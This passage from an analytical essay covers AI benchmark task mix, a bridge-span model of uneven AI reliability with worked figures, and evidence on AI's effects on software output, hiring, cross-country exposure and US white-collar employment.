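The models tie on the benchmark, but at this firm they differ by 16 points. A software company with the opposite mix would prefer model A by the same margin. A similar difference in task mix could explain why Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI while Astra leads on GDPx. Gans recommends that AI companies report results by type of task so that employers can apply their own weights. He also recommends that employers check their mix of tasks before committing to a model.

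Even an employer who knows the average for its own work may not know which answers to trust. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines tasks as points along a river and the things a model knows as the pillars of a bridge. Between two pillars the model has to guess, and it guesses worse the further apart they are. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span they experience is

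0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If the pillars stand at random places, the span around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average span. Whether this applies to a real benchmark depends on how its designers choose the tasks. A benchmark that counts every span once would give too favourable a result, but one that samples at random from users' actual tasks would give the right average.

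In the model, the average squared error within a span of length *X* is *X*/6. A user gains 1 − error/*q* from relying on AI for a task and 0 from not using it, where *q* is larger if mistakes are cheap or easy to spot. With *q* set at 1, AI is worth using for everything only if the experienced span is below 6 metres. Doubling the number of pillars halves every span:

| | Spans of 2 and 8 metres | Spans of 1 and 4 metres |
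|---|---|---|
| Experienced span | 6.8 metres | 3.4 metres |
| Gain from using AI for every task | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain from using AI only on spans where it helps | 0.13 | 0.43 |

At first, AI is useful only to people who can tell where it is reliable, and everyone else is right to avoid it. After the improvement, it is worth using everywhere, and knowing its weak spots no longer helps in this example. The bridge is still as uneven in relative terms, since users still cover 80% of the distance on the longer spans.

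A user who can't tell the spans apart switches from never using AI to using it for everything as soon as the experienced span falls below 6 metres. Steady progress can therefore cause sudden adoption. The change would be more gradual across an economy, because mistakes do more harm to some users than to others.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much it is worth to know in advance which projects an AI will complete acceptably. If Fable 5 used its whole $150 budget on every project, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, well above the average price of $600, and would still have to identify the acceptable results. A client who knew in advance which projects would succeed would pay at most $150 for each. Gans argues that when tasks vary in many ways, users are slow to learn which ones AI will do well.

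### From capability to output and jobs

A model that does a task well may still have little effect on what a firm produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Releasing software also involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and dealing with users.

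A rough calculation shows how these other steps could account for the difference. If coding takes up 36% of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77% of what it was. The same people can then produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only 56% more. The calculation assumes the extra coding is useful, which it may not be, since AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody needs.

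Anthropic may be further along in using agents than almost any other employer. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises the company's October study of its own workforce, which reported that by August its agents worked six hours for every hour its people worked. Yet in interactive sessions the agent spent 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer, so even an infinitely fast model would shorten those sessions by only a fifth unless people also answered faster or delegated more.

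The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% over roughly the same period. This suggests that growth at Anthropic now creates mostly senior jobs, though one AI company is a poor guide to other employers. The number of juniors hired may not have fallen. If total technical hires had tripled from 100 to 300, for example, the number of juniors among them would have stayed at 27.

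*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) calculates AI exposure for 141 countries by averaging the exposure of each country's occupations, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. An increase of 0.10 is associated with a 19-percentage-point rise in the share of working-age people who use generative AI.

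Exposure therefore predicts adoption better than one might expect from a measure of what is technically possible. But income alone accounts for 77% of the variation in exposure between countries, so exposure may predict adoption partly because people in rich countries have better internet access and can afford subscriptions. Murugan and colleagues stress that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, and that the data can't yet show how AI has affected wages or employment across countries.

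US employment figures are suggestive but hard to interpret. According to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report treats AI as only a possible cause.

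AI can't easily explain the start of that decline, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a few weeks old and no model could do long office tasks reliably. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic are other plausible causes. AI is a more plausible cause in later years, but firms may also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do, in which case employment can fall before AI can do the work.

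Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That total is a seventh of the white-collar shortfall. The layoff count relies on companies' own explanations, and an executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. It also misses jobs that disappear when someone leaves and the firm doesn't replace them.

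### Which disagreements about pace concern capability

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. These views are partly compatible, because firms could still take many years to reorganise around AI that reached expert level in 2030.

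Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Patel about how much harder open-ended work is for AI than other tasks, and about whether progress in mathematics and coding carries over to judgement and design. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on the rest. For Patel to be right, that gap has to close within about four years.

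Results on Epoch AI's staff tasks support Kapoor and colleagues' view of current AI, because models did worst on the tasks that needed judgement. The Remote Labor Index gives some support to Patel. Its best automation rate rose sixfold in less than eight months, even though its projects include a lot of design and video work, which an AI judge couldn't grade reliably.

Benchmark correlations and the spread of task difficulty alone can't be used to predict how long firms will take to adopt AI that is already good enough. Firms also have to check quality, change contracts, retrain people and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Epoch AI began handing over basic charts once a model could make them, but its staff study AI for a living and the task was small. A hospital or a bank would probably take longer to make the same decision.

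Adoption could still speed up as AI improves, because an AI as good as the best managers and engineers could work out how to reorganise a firm and do much of the retraining and checking itself. The exceptions would be where laws, customers or the people in charge held adoption back.
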